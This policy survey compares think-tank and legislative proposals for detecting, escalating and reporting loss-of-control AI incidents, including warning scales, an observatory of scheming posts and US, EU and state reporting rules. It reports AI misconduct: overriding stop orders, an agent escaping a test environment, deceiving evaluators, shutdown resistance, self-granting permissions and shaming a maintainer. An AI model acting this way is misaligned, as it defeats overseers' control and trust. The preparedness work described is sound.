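# Security think-tank proposals for government preparedness against loss-of-control AI

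## What a loss-of-control emergency is and who has planned for one

A loss-of-control emergency is a crisis in which an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system acts outside the limits people have set for it and those responsible cannot bring it back within them. Since 2023, a handful of security and resilience institutes in the United States and Britain have asked how a government should respond: how officials would learn of the crisis, who would declare an emergency, and whether anyone could lawfully order the system to be shut down. Their proposals borrow heavily from planning for pandemics and cyberattacks, but differ a good deal in how much they would give officials to do.

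The working definition comes from *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a paper from RAND, an American nonprofit research institution. The paper defines loss of control as a situation where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The words "autonomous" and "general-purpose" exclude a faulty autopilot or a trading program built for one job. The definition doesn't specify how inadequate oversight must be before control counts as lost.

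Misuse by people is a separate danger. If a terrorist gets a model to help design a pathogen, the government has someone to arrest or deter. In a loss of control there may be no such person, because it can happen without anyone wanting it. Goldstein's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, treats the two as dimensions of a single crisis, and a single incident can involve both. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a foreign state that steals a powerful American model, runs it without proper safeguards and then loses control of it.

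Ordinary system failure is harder to distinguish from loss of control. Software often crashes, but the operator can usually switch it off or restore an earlier version. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, say control is lost when the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. They also see precedents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where machines have exceeded their operators' ability to intervene. The comparison supports the claim that complex machines can escape supervision for a time. It is less useful for understanding the warning signs that Somani and colleagues list for advanced AI models, including deception and autonomous replication, because nuclear reactors do neither.

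A Senate bill of September 2025, summarized by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, defines loss of control more broadly, to include a system that deviates from established rules or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this would include many everyday malfunctions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control by severity and persistence instead of setting a single threshold.

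### The systems and the institutes that test them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems that run on them. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) adopts the British government's 2024 definition, which covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model therefore stops counting as frontier AI when newer ones overtake it.

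Most frontier models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text. An AI agent is such a model with tools that let it run code or use online accounts and carry a task through many steps by itself. A model's weights are the file of numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it, so almost every emergency plan covers guarding the weights.

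Two government bodies appear throughout the plans. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests advanced models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration restructured and renamed it in June 2025. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, have routinely and voluntarily given both institutes early access to their models. According to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), CAISI received between $10 million and $20 million in fiscal year 2025, while AISI had an initial $134 million and was due another $88 million for fiscal 2026.

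### Preparedness as distinct from prevention

Prevention aims to keep AI under human control by training models to pursue what their makers intend, limiting what they can access, and protecting their weights. Emergency preparedness puts people, powers and equipment in place beforehand in case prevention fails. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, finds extensive research on prevention and very little on what to do once a system is operating outside human control.

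The planners borrow from fields where nobody knows when the next disaster will come or exactly what form it will take. Wasil and colleagues point to the White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, whose job is to detect biological threats, ensure that federal plans exist for specific ones, keep the President informed and coordinate the agencies. The AI emergency unit they propose would do much the same, but it would forecast dangerous AI capabilities instead of monitoring disease. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank on extreme risks, has modeled its framework on the country's approach to biological security. According to Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the framework separates prevention from preparation and response, and applies a lesson from COVID-19 that governments should prepare for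 unlikely events with very large effects.

Cyber planning provides more of the structures needed for a response. Egan and colleagues cite the Cyber Response Group, a committee of senior federal security officials created by a presidential memorandum in 2016. It meets regularly, even when there is no crisis, and can set up a separate group to run the response to a major attack, as it did after the SolarWinds breach of 2020. Cyber planning also shows that written plans can be neglected, since the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 went eight years without substantive revision.

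Neither model fits perfectly. Somani and colleagues warn that AI models may act differently under test than in use, whereas a virus does not change its behavior because a laboratory is watching. The planners also return repeatedly to prevention in their own scenarios. Wasil and colleagues argue that the best time to intervene is before AI systems set off a runaway acceleration in AI research. For stolen weights, they want most of the preparation to be preventive because nobody can recall a leaked copy. If they are right, a plan that starts only when control fails would probably be too late.

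### The planning documents and their authors

Most of the planning is in five documents. Wasil and colleagues wrote theirs, published in 2024, for the American federal government. Its four authors included researchers from Georgetown University and Convergence Analysis. RAND's report, published on July 30, 2025, covers only loss of control, and its recommendations are for governments, testing institutes and AI developers.

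CLTR's September 2025 report examines whether Britain is ready for AI security incidents. It is written mainly for the government, which was then preparing an AI bill. It proposes several measures, including emergency powers over AI companies.

On November 20, 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a report by Egan and colleagues for American policymakers. They treat loss of control as one danger alongside AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. They argue for preparedness partly to protect the AI industry. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, they write, the United States approved no new nuclear reactors for more than 30 years, and one badly handled AI incident could provoke a similar backlash. They want federal agencies to adopt a definition of "AI incident" that distinguishes between attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures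 or misuse whose effects spread to infrastructure or national security.

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published a report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues for policymakers, companies and researchers. It applies indications and warning, the intelligence practice of watching a fixed list of signs that a threat is approaching. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conceded that there was hard evidence of AI's potential for misuse, but not yet for loss of control. That concession soon became outdated when OpenAI disclosed, in July 2026, what CNAS describes as the first publicly known escape of AI models from an isolated testing environment.

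RAND, CNAS and IST are security institutes that work on AI among other subjects. CLTR, which works on several kinds of extreme risk, falls somewhere between them and specialist AI-risk groups such as Convergence Analysis, the Transformative Futures Institute and Apollo Research, where Stix and colleagues work. The division between security institutes and specialists is not sharp. IST developed its framework in closed meetings with AI companies and AI safety researchers, and it cites both RAND and the Apollo report when it defines the risk. Agreement among these reports is therefore partly a result of their drawing on one another's sources.

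### Testing a government against a story

Wasil and colleagues assessed the federal government's preparedness for three threats: loss of control over an AI system that speeds up AI research, theft of model weights, and biological weapons developed with a publicly released model. For each threat, they wrote a plausible scenario, asked how officials could detect it and then prevent or respond to it, and noted the gaps.

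In the loss-of-control story, a company's previous model made its research two to three times as fast, and the new one makes it about ten times as fast. Tests suggest the new model will soon be able to deceive its overseers reliably and break out of its containment software. The company's safety team asks for a slower pace, but its leaders refuse because they fear a less careful competitor will get there first. Some employees are worried enough to alert the government but don't know whom to contact. Within days or months, the system is better than the best human scientists, and few people at the company can follow its experiments.

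The federal arrangements of 2024 looked inadequate for that scenario. Government testers depended on companies to give them access voluntarily, and the reporting rules then in force required companies to share the results of safety tests but not to run any. Under the proposal, the federal government would halt the system's development, secure its weights and convene AI and national security experts within the first 48 hours after the warning signs appear.

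An exercise like this is useful for finding gaps, such as a phone number or legal power that officials would need but don't have. It cannot show how likely the scenario is, and Wasil and colleagues do not claim that it can. They list five assumptions behind their scenarios, including that AI capabilities could grow faster than the techniques for controlling them, and they call the specific takeover that ends their story "quite unlikely" on its own.

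### RAND's three stages

Somani and colleagues divide the response to a loss of control into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. Detection means noticing that a system is slipping out of control, or is about to. Escalation means passing the warning to people with authority and deciding that it calls for an emergency response. Containment and mitigation mean stopping the system from spreading and limiting the damage.

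The paper's central finding is that governments and the other parties involved have no common framework for analyzing or responding to loss-of-control risks. This is a problem of detection, the first stage, but it weakens the later stages too. The parties do not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, how safeguards would interact with those capabilities, or what the best warning signs are. Detection therefore rests largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside checking. At the escalation stage, companies' published safety frameworks follow no consistent approach, and no clear threshold marks when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment depends on unfinished technical research. The paper says that firewalls and malware detection remain essential but may be insufficient, and that containment may fail if a system gains control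 of significant resources before anyone notices.

The Future Society, another specialist group, similarly complains that the US federal government has no plan for when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, although California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents.

### Five questions for any proposal

A recommendation can be sensible without giving anyone a specific task. The table examines whether one recommendation from RAND's summary and one from the CNAS report specify who should act, what should trigger the action, under what authority, how quickly, and with what money and staff.

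| Question | Somani and colleagues: enhance cross-sector and international coordination | Egan and colleagues: fund CAISI at $59.2 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | AI developers, testing institutes and "relevant government departments", with no leader among them | The US government, through the federal budget |
| On what trigger? | None stated | None needed for annual funding |
| Under what power? | None stated | The ordinary power to spend public money |
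| Within what time? | None stated | Every fiscal year |
| With what money and staff? | None stated | $59.2 million a year, partly to attract AI specialists |

A minister could accept the RAND recommendation in full and still not know whom to contact to act on it, though a report that sets an agenda can fairly leave some details to others. The CNAS figure is specific enough for a government to put in a budget and for critics to check. It is roughly three to six times what CAISI received in fiscal 2025, and about 0.05 percent of the $109.1 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2024.

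Egan and colleagues also explain why the sum matters for staffing. In the standards agency's 2025 budget request, the best-paid post listed under AI evaluation paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity for a job on its own evaluation team. A larger CAISI could hire more evaluators and might spot a dangerous system sooner, but a bigger budget alone would not give it the authority to order the system shut down.

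## Early warning by governments and intelligence agencies

A government cannot respond to a loss of control over AI until somebody notices it, and the people best placed to notice work for AI companies. Intelligence agencies faced a similar problem during the Cold War, when the best evidence of a coming attack lay inside closed countries. Working from outside, American analysts used a method called indications and warning to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and equipment buildups. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply the method to AI.

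### How the method works

Analysts start with a scenario so that they know what a sign might indicate. For a ground invasion, they would list the observable steps an army has to take first, such as moving fuel toward a border or opening field hospitals. They then assign each step to a collector with some chance of seeing it, such as a satellite office or an embassy. They also agree on alert levels beforehand, so that nobody has to argue about an incomplete pattern while forces are moving. When the evidence reaches a given level, a named official gets a briefing and, if planners have prepared one, a short list of responses.

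In intelligence work, an indicator is a sign that analysts expect to see if a threat is developing, and an indication is evidence that the sign has appeared. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven indicators for AI: scheming (covertly pursuing goals its makers did not intend), manipulation of people, deception, resistance to shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal outside training, and gradual drift from intended behavior.

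According to the paper that lists them, all seven behaviors have already been seen in laboratories and in products. The list is therefore less useful as a warning than it first appears, and an analyst has to consider how often a behavior occurs, how much damage it does and whether several behaviors occur together.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a six-level alert scale for loss-of-control AI. At Level 0, nobody has observed any indicator. Level 1 covers behavior seen only in research or controlled tests, Level 2 isolated incidents in products, and Level 3 a consistent pattern across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work.

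The escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 fits this scale badly. The models were being tested, which suggests Level 1, but they escaped the test environment. The scale, as summarized, also does not assign an official or an action to any level, although indications and warning are meant to let people plan their responses in advance.

### A worked example

Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research, as in the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, and the model starts trying to get around its containment software. A warning office might list five warning signs.

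| Sign | Who sees it first | How an official might learn of it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores jump for hacking or autonomous AI research | The company's evaluation team | Through CAISI or AISI, if the company shares the internal version | The model met similar tests in training |
| Computing use rises with no training run scheduled | The company and its cloud provider | From either of them, if a rule or agreement calls for it | Staff started an experiment and did not log it |
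| The research network makes unexplained connections to outside machines | Company security staff, or the owner of the machine at the other end | Through a call to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Misconfigured software, or a human intruder |
| Researchers say they no longer understand the experiments | Employees | Through an interview, a hotline or a whistleblower | An office quarrel |
| Released versions ignore orders or hide what they did | The public | By monitoring social media | Ordinary malfunction |

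None of these signs would justify urgently alerting a president. A single sign might prompt a phone call to the company, while a high hacking score combined with unexplained outside connections might justify a briefing the same day. The first four signs all appear inside the company, so an office that could see only the fifth would be monitoring released products while the dangerous model was still in the laboratory.

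Wasil and colleagues propose that officials interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps monthly, and staff a hotline with people trained to recognize an AI emergency. They also suggest watching public sources for rapid purchases of AI hardware, as analysts already watch for military procurement.

Monthly interviews should be frequent enough to detect a gradual loss of control, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think is the most likely kind. But the fastest version of Wasil and colleagues' scenario could begin and end between two interviews, and only someone already inside the company would be likely to detect it.

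### Proposals for a warning center

An early American plan for government monitoring of AI risk came from outside the security think tanks. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, the State Department commissioned a report on AI risk in November 2022 from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm founded the year before. The firm interviewed more than 200 people and released its plan in March 2024. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) carries a disclaimer on its title page that its views are not those of the State Department or the US government.

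The plan proposes an "AI observatory", which VentureBeat describes as a government center for evaluating and analyzing AI threats and sharing the results. Its section on incident response also calls for a framework of indications and warnings for advanced AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, alongside training for officials and a contingency plan. Pairing warnings with preparation is sensible, since an observatory without a plan could only report threats.

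The CNAS (2025) report by Egan and colleagues instead proposes making CAISI, an existing body, the government's technical center for AI and the lead agency on AI risks. Other departments would keep their specialties. The Energy Department, for example, has experts on nuclear and other weapons who can judge whether a model's answers are dangerous, but few agencies can keep up with the models themselves.

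CNAS also argues for testing models before release, because once a frontier model shows a capability, cheaper, foreign and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) reliably show it soon afterwards. Testing an American model today therefore shows officials what criminals and foreign states will have later, giving them time to strengthen infrastructure or biological defenses. The argument works well for misuse but is weaker for loss of control, because the first model to show the capability may itself be the one that escapes, leaving officials no time to prepare.

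The arrangement depends on companies volunteering their models. CNAS found that the documentation for Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4 did not mention sharing information with the government. Disclosure can also bring criticism, as it did for Anthropic when it reported that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, often tried to contact police or journalists about serious misconduct by users. Later tests found that several competitors' models sometimes did much the same. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, for fear of liability and regulation. CNAS wants the White House science office and CAISI to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary system fails.

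Somani and colleagues would start a step earlier, by having governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, developers and researchers standardize their tests, and governments track computing resources. Records of who owns large clusters of chips would help officials identify who can train a frontier model and might expose an unexplained surge in computing resources, but officials would learn little from them about how a model behaves once it is trained.

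The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes a coordinator to sort incoming reports and forward each to a lead agency. In its example, CISA confirms that a new AI system can find weaknesses in old software, then arranges for the developer and infrastructure operators to use the system to find and patch them. The plan dates from when an executive order still required developers to report.

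In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a council that would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the current signals is and what to do now if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in knowledge and concrete steps. She argues that this needs no new agency or statute, and cites a CISA program that already brought AI labs, infrastructure operators and officials together to share threat information. It is probably the quickest of these proposals to set up, but without new legal powers the council would have to rely on whatever information companies chose to share.

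### The official bodies that exist

CAISI is the closest thing the United States has to a civilian warning body. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to work with other agencies on evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and in September 2025 it published a comparison of leading American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes that Congress authorize both CAISI and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats as centers of AI foresight, and give them more money and protection from political turnover. CAISI's name and mission have already changed, which shows why its supporters might want that protection.

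Anthropic's 2026 release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, tested the government's ability to anticipate advances in AI. The White House hastily assembled an interagency task force after the release, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that CISA still had no access to the model weeks later. CISA perhaps had the most urgent use for it, because the agency is responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure.

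Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarking of frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the same authority sets the standards and verifies models against them, with no outside expert in a position to catch its errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers as independent assessors.

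In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose remit includes AGI. The committee is responsible for longer-range forecasting and policy for the armed forces, not day-to-day monitoring of civilian laboratories. Its work could help analysts choose scenarios, the first step in the method.

### Britain's count of AI misbehavior

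Britain's most ambitious attempt at monitoring is outside government, though AISI funded it. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) built a prototype observatory at CLTR that searches X for posts sharing screenshots of, or links to, people's exchanges with AI systems. They looked for scheming and for "scheming-related" behavior, a wider category that includes open disobedience.

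Their search terms brought in 3,391,950 posts between October 12, 2025, and March 12, 2026. A cheap language model filtered out about 95 percent of them. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, with instructions to choose the lower score in uncertain cases and treat doubtful incidents as ordinary errors. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so growing discussion of AI cannot easily explain the increase.

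In one case, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user was ordering it to stop. In another, a Gemini agent restricted to planning reportedly launched a second agent that had permission to change code. The highest-scoring incident, and the only one to score 8, involved matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a maintainer rejected code that an agent had submitted, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him.

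Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score, which the team reserved for cases with partial evidence, minor behavior or some doubt about credibility. The total therefore depends heavily on one model's judgment of borderline cases. To check that judgment, two experts scored 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model matched the experts' consensus at 0.77, while the experts matched each other at 0.70. That is a good result, but the sample was small. The team had also chosen the posts to include examples of each behavior, so the result may overstate how well the model scores the borderline cases that make up most of the count.

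A bigger problem is that nobody outside the companies knows how many AI conversations took place, so outsiders can't calculate the rate of misbehavior. Several popular agents came out during the study, including the open-source OpenClaw in November. If five times as many people were running agents in March as in October, an unchanged rate of misbehavior would produce much the same graph. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that users may have become more likely to post good evidence. They warn that the worst damage they found, such as deleted databases, may have come from agents misunderstanding instructions rather than from a covert aim.

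Later figures do not show a steady rise either. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, puts the July 2026 count at over 300, nearly double June's. If the observatory's method has stayed the same, June was well below the 319 recorded in the month to March 12. Eastern Eye reports the same July figures and says the observatory counts an incident as loss of control when clear evidence suggests scheming or related behavior. A coding assistant that lies about having saved a file can qualify. RAND's definition is much narrower, and a minister who read "300 loss-of-control incidents" without knowing the difference would be badly misled.

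These incidents fit Level 3 on the alert scale proposed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. One could also argue for Level 4, because agents have permanently destroyed users' files, which is measurable harm, and it is unclear whether Level 4 requires all of its conditions or only one. Officials using the scale would need this clarified before more incidents occur.

Still, the observatory can be faster than official channels. The European Union's AI Act gives companies between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, whereas a post on X can reach an analyst within minutes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found that the AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on news stories, had captured only a small fraction of their cases. However, the observatory cannot detect incidents involving a model that has no public users, and the scenario by Wasil and colleagues begins with such a model.

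### Obstacles to a reliable warning

RAND found that experts do not agree on the best warning signs, partly because tests can mislead in both directions. A model that recognizes a test may hide what it can do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments in which safety training sometimes taught deceptive models to spot evaluations and conceal their unsafe behavior more effectively. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues report criticism that some prompts in such experiments invite the model to play an evil AI and so exaggerate the danger. The observatory also found cases in which Gemini, in ordinary use, mistook a real request for a test and adjusted its answers. Officials should therefore take only a little reassurance from a clean evaluation, and should seek other evidence after an alarming one before anyone declares an emergency.

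Open-weight models are even harder to monitor. Somani and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, anyone can modify and run a copy without a developer monitoring it. Testing the leading closed models would partly help because, as CNAS argues, it gives officials some idea of what downloadable models will soon be able to do. Officials still would not know who is running a copy or what it is doing.

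Few people can interpret the evidence, and those who can design a good evaluation also have the skills for better-paid work training models. CNAS suggests borrowing specialists from federally funded research centers, which can see sensitive government data while keeping some independence, although classified work limits how much the government can hand over. The officials who would receive a warning also need to understand it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ran two tabletop crisis exercises and found a gap in knowledge about what loss of control could entail. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, national security officials have heard of runaway AI research but rank it below China and AI-enabled weapons. Officials with those priorities could delay acting on a correct warning.

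American law also treats foreign and domestic laboratories very differently. Intelligence agencies can use most of their usual methods abroad, and the AI Action Plan recommends that agencies monitor foreign frontier projects with national security implications. A researcher at IAPS, an AI policy institute, supports this and notes that DeepSeek caught many policymakers off guard even though some public sources had discussed its significance months earlier. The problem in that case was inattention, which more spying would not necessarily have fixed.

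US intelligence agencies have much less authority at home than abroad. Under the National Security Act of 1947, the CIA has no police or subpoena powers and no internal security function. Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies collect information about "United States persons" only under procedures approved by the attorney general. The term covers most companies incorporated in the country, so the National Security Agency cannot collect information on a laboratory in San Francisco as freely as on one in Hangzhou.

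CNAS points to Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, as one power that does apply to domestic companies. It allows the president to order studies of an industry and subpoena information for national defense, and the government carried out 17 such studies between 2018 and 2024. The act's authorization lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress had not renewed it by November 1.

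## Reporting duties for AI companies

Officials will probably depend on companies to report the first signs of a loss of control. A 2023 federal executive order required some reporting, but President Trump revoked it in 2025. California and New York have since passed their own laws, the European Union has separate rules, and two bills in Congress would create a national reporting duty.

A reporting rule has to specify which events count, which companies must report them and to whom. It also needs a deadline, a starting point for that deadline, a penalty for failing to report and some indication of what the recipient may do next. California's law is worth examining closely because its weak points are easy to miss on a first reading.

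### California's rule, part by part

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the duty to report falls on anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident":

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury;
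- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A model could therefore copy itself to servers on another continent without its developer having to report it to the state, as long as it hurt nobody, caused no enormous damage and had not deceived the developer. Without an injury, the escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 would probably count only under the fourth heading, and lawyers could argue for weeks about whether the models had deceived anyone.

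A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The 24-hour deadline applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, so it may not apply if a model has broken into a hospital network but no patient has yet been harmed. The developer must send the urgent notice to whichever police or public safety agency is "appropriate", and would have to work out which one during a crisis.

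Ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must review them and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The law does not give the office power to inspect the developer's systems or order containment measures.

A "large" developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to report. The maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty if they fail to do so.

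### Three proposals from the institutes

*A proposal for an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that companies write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident.

A company might claim that its model cannot help someone with technical skills but no cyber expertise attack critical infrastructure, and support the claim with a trial in which novices look for software vulnerabilities with and without the model. If the company later finds the model helping an intruder carry out an attack on an electrical substation, the claim is false and the company has to report it, even if the power has not gone out.

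The advantage of this design is that companies do much of the thinking beforehand. Ortega contrasts it with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" listed harms. An engineer on night duty who learns that someone plans to use the model against a water treatment plant may be unable to judge whether the plan could plausibly lead to such harms, particularly if no water expert is available. Checking the event against a list of written claims should be easier.

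The company would have 24 hours from discovery to notify a government agency, by an emergency phone line or a short form. The agency would coordinate containment where necessary. Afterwards, it could demand access to the model, its logs and the relevant documents to find the cause, and could order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. In Ortega's worked example, a company finds that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to employees of the electricity grid. The company notifies the agency after six hours, and the agency warns the grid. Twenty days later, investigators start tracing the attack to a new method of bypassing the model's safety filter. The agency then requires developers to test their models against similar methods before release.

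This is the most complete of the institutes' reporting schemes, but a company that makes fewer claims will have fewer incidents to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would help, but it would turn a reporting rule into something close to a licensing system. Ortega does not say how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, or whether the scheme would apply to open-weight models.

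The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 scheme covers capabilities more than accidents. It borrows from software security, where someone who discovers a flaw tells the people able to fix it before telling the public. A developer that found a dangerous capability in a model would tell a government coordinator, who would alert the agencies best placed to prepare defenses. The Federation of American Scientists has published a similar plan for a coordinator. Like CNAS's case for testing before release, the scheme suits misuse better than loss of control. It would help with loss of control only if tests revealed the worrying capability, such as the ability to copy itself between machines, well before the model used it.

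CLTR's 2024 proposal for Britain is broader and more modest. British regulators collect reports of accidents in their own fields, but an incident involving a general-purpose model may fall outside all of them. CLTR wanted the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to find those gaps with the regulators' help, start reporting incidents in the government's own use of AI, and build up a pilot database and a staff to investigate the incidents in it. Most entries would not involve loss of control, but the system might still give officials some practice at handling AI incidents before a serious one occurred.

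### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and a replacement on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's four kinds of incident and also counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. But it gives companies only 72 hours to make most reports.

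The recipient also changed during the bill's passage. The law firm Willkie (2025) described an earlier version that would have sent reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division. The reports will now go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must give that office the names of three contacts.

Developers may sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which specifies how to meet the AI Act's general duty to report serious incidents. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health or property. The cybersecurity category includes a model copying out its own weights, even if nobody is injured.

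LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows the state laws but removes the injury requirement, so any loss of control of a frontier model would count, as would any theft of its weights. The bill does not define loss of control, so a developer might reasonably wonder whether a single agent disobeying instructions is enough.

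A narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, had one Republican sponsor and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). It has the broadest list of reportable events. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report behavior suggesting that a model was trying to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access. They would also report dangerous capabilities in hacking, weapons development and AI research, which makes the bill similar to the 2024 disclosure scheme. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers to cover.

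| Rule | Does a loss of control count if nobody is hurt? | Deadline and starting moment | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega (proposal) | Yes, if it weakens a claim in the company's case | 24 hours from discovery | An unnamed government agency | None specified |
| SB 53 (California law) | Mainly if the model deceived its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
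| RAISE Act (New York law from 2027) | As in California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the model copies out its own weights, for example | 2 to 15 days from learning of the model's involvement | EU AI Office | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
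| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Yes, including attempts | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner for imminent or ongoing danger | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million per day |

The FRONTIER Act could also override the state rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and it names the California and New York laws among the bill's targets. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, gives the usual reason, which is to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Here, the national rule would be stricter than either state's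 on the events most relevant to loss of control.

Another House bill, the Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would create a voluntary program to collect reports of AI flaws in a national database. The standards agency would run it with advice from CISA. The program could improve shared definitions, but companies could avoid disclosing embarrassing flaws by not taking part.

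### When the clock starts

A 24-hour reporting deadline can produce a later report than a 72-hour one if its clock starts later. Suppose a company's monitoring software flags a strange outside connection on day 1, and by day 3 engineers have enough facts to reasonably believe that a model has escaped. The company's lawyers want certainty, and an internal review confirms the escape on day 12. A 72-hour deadline that starts at reasonable belief would fall on day 6, while a 24-hour deadline that starts at confirmation would fall on day 13.

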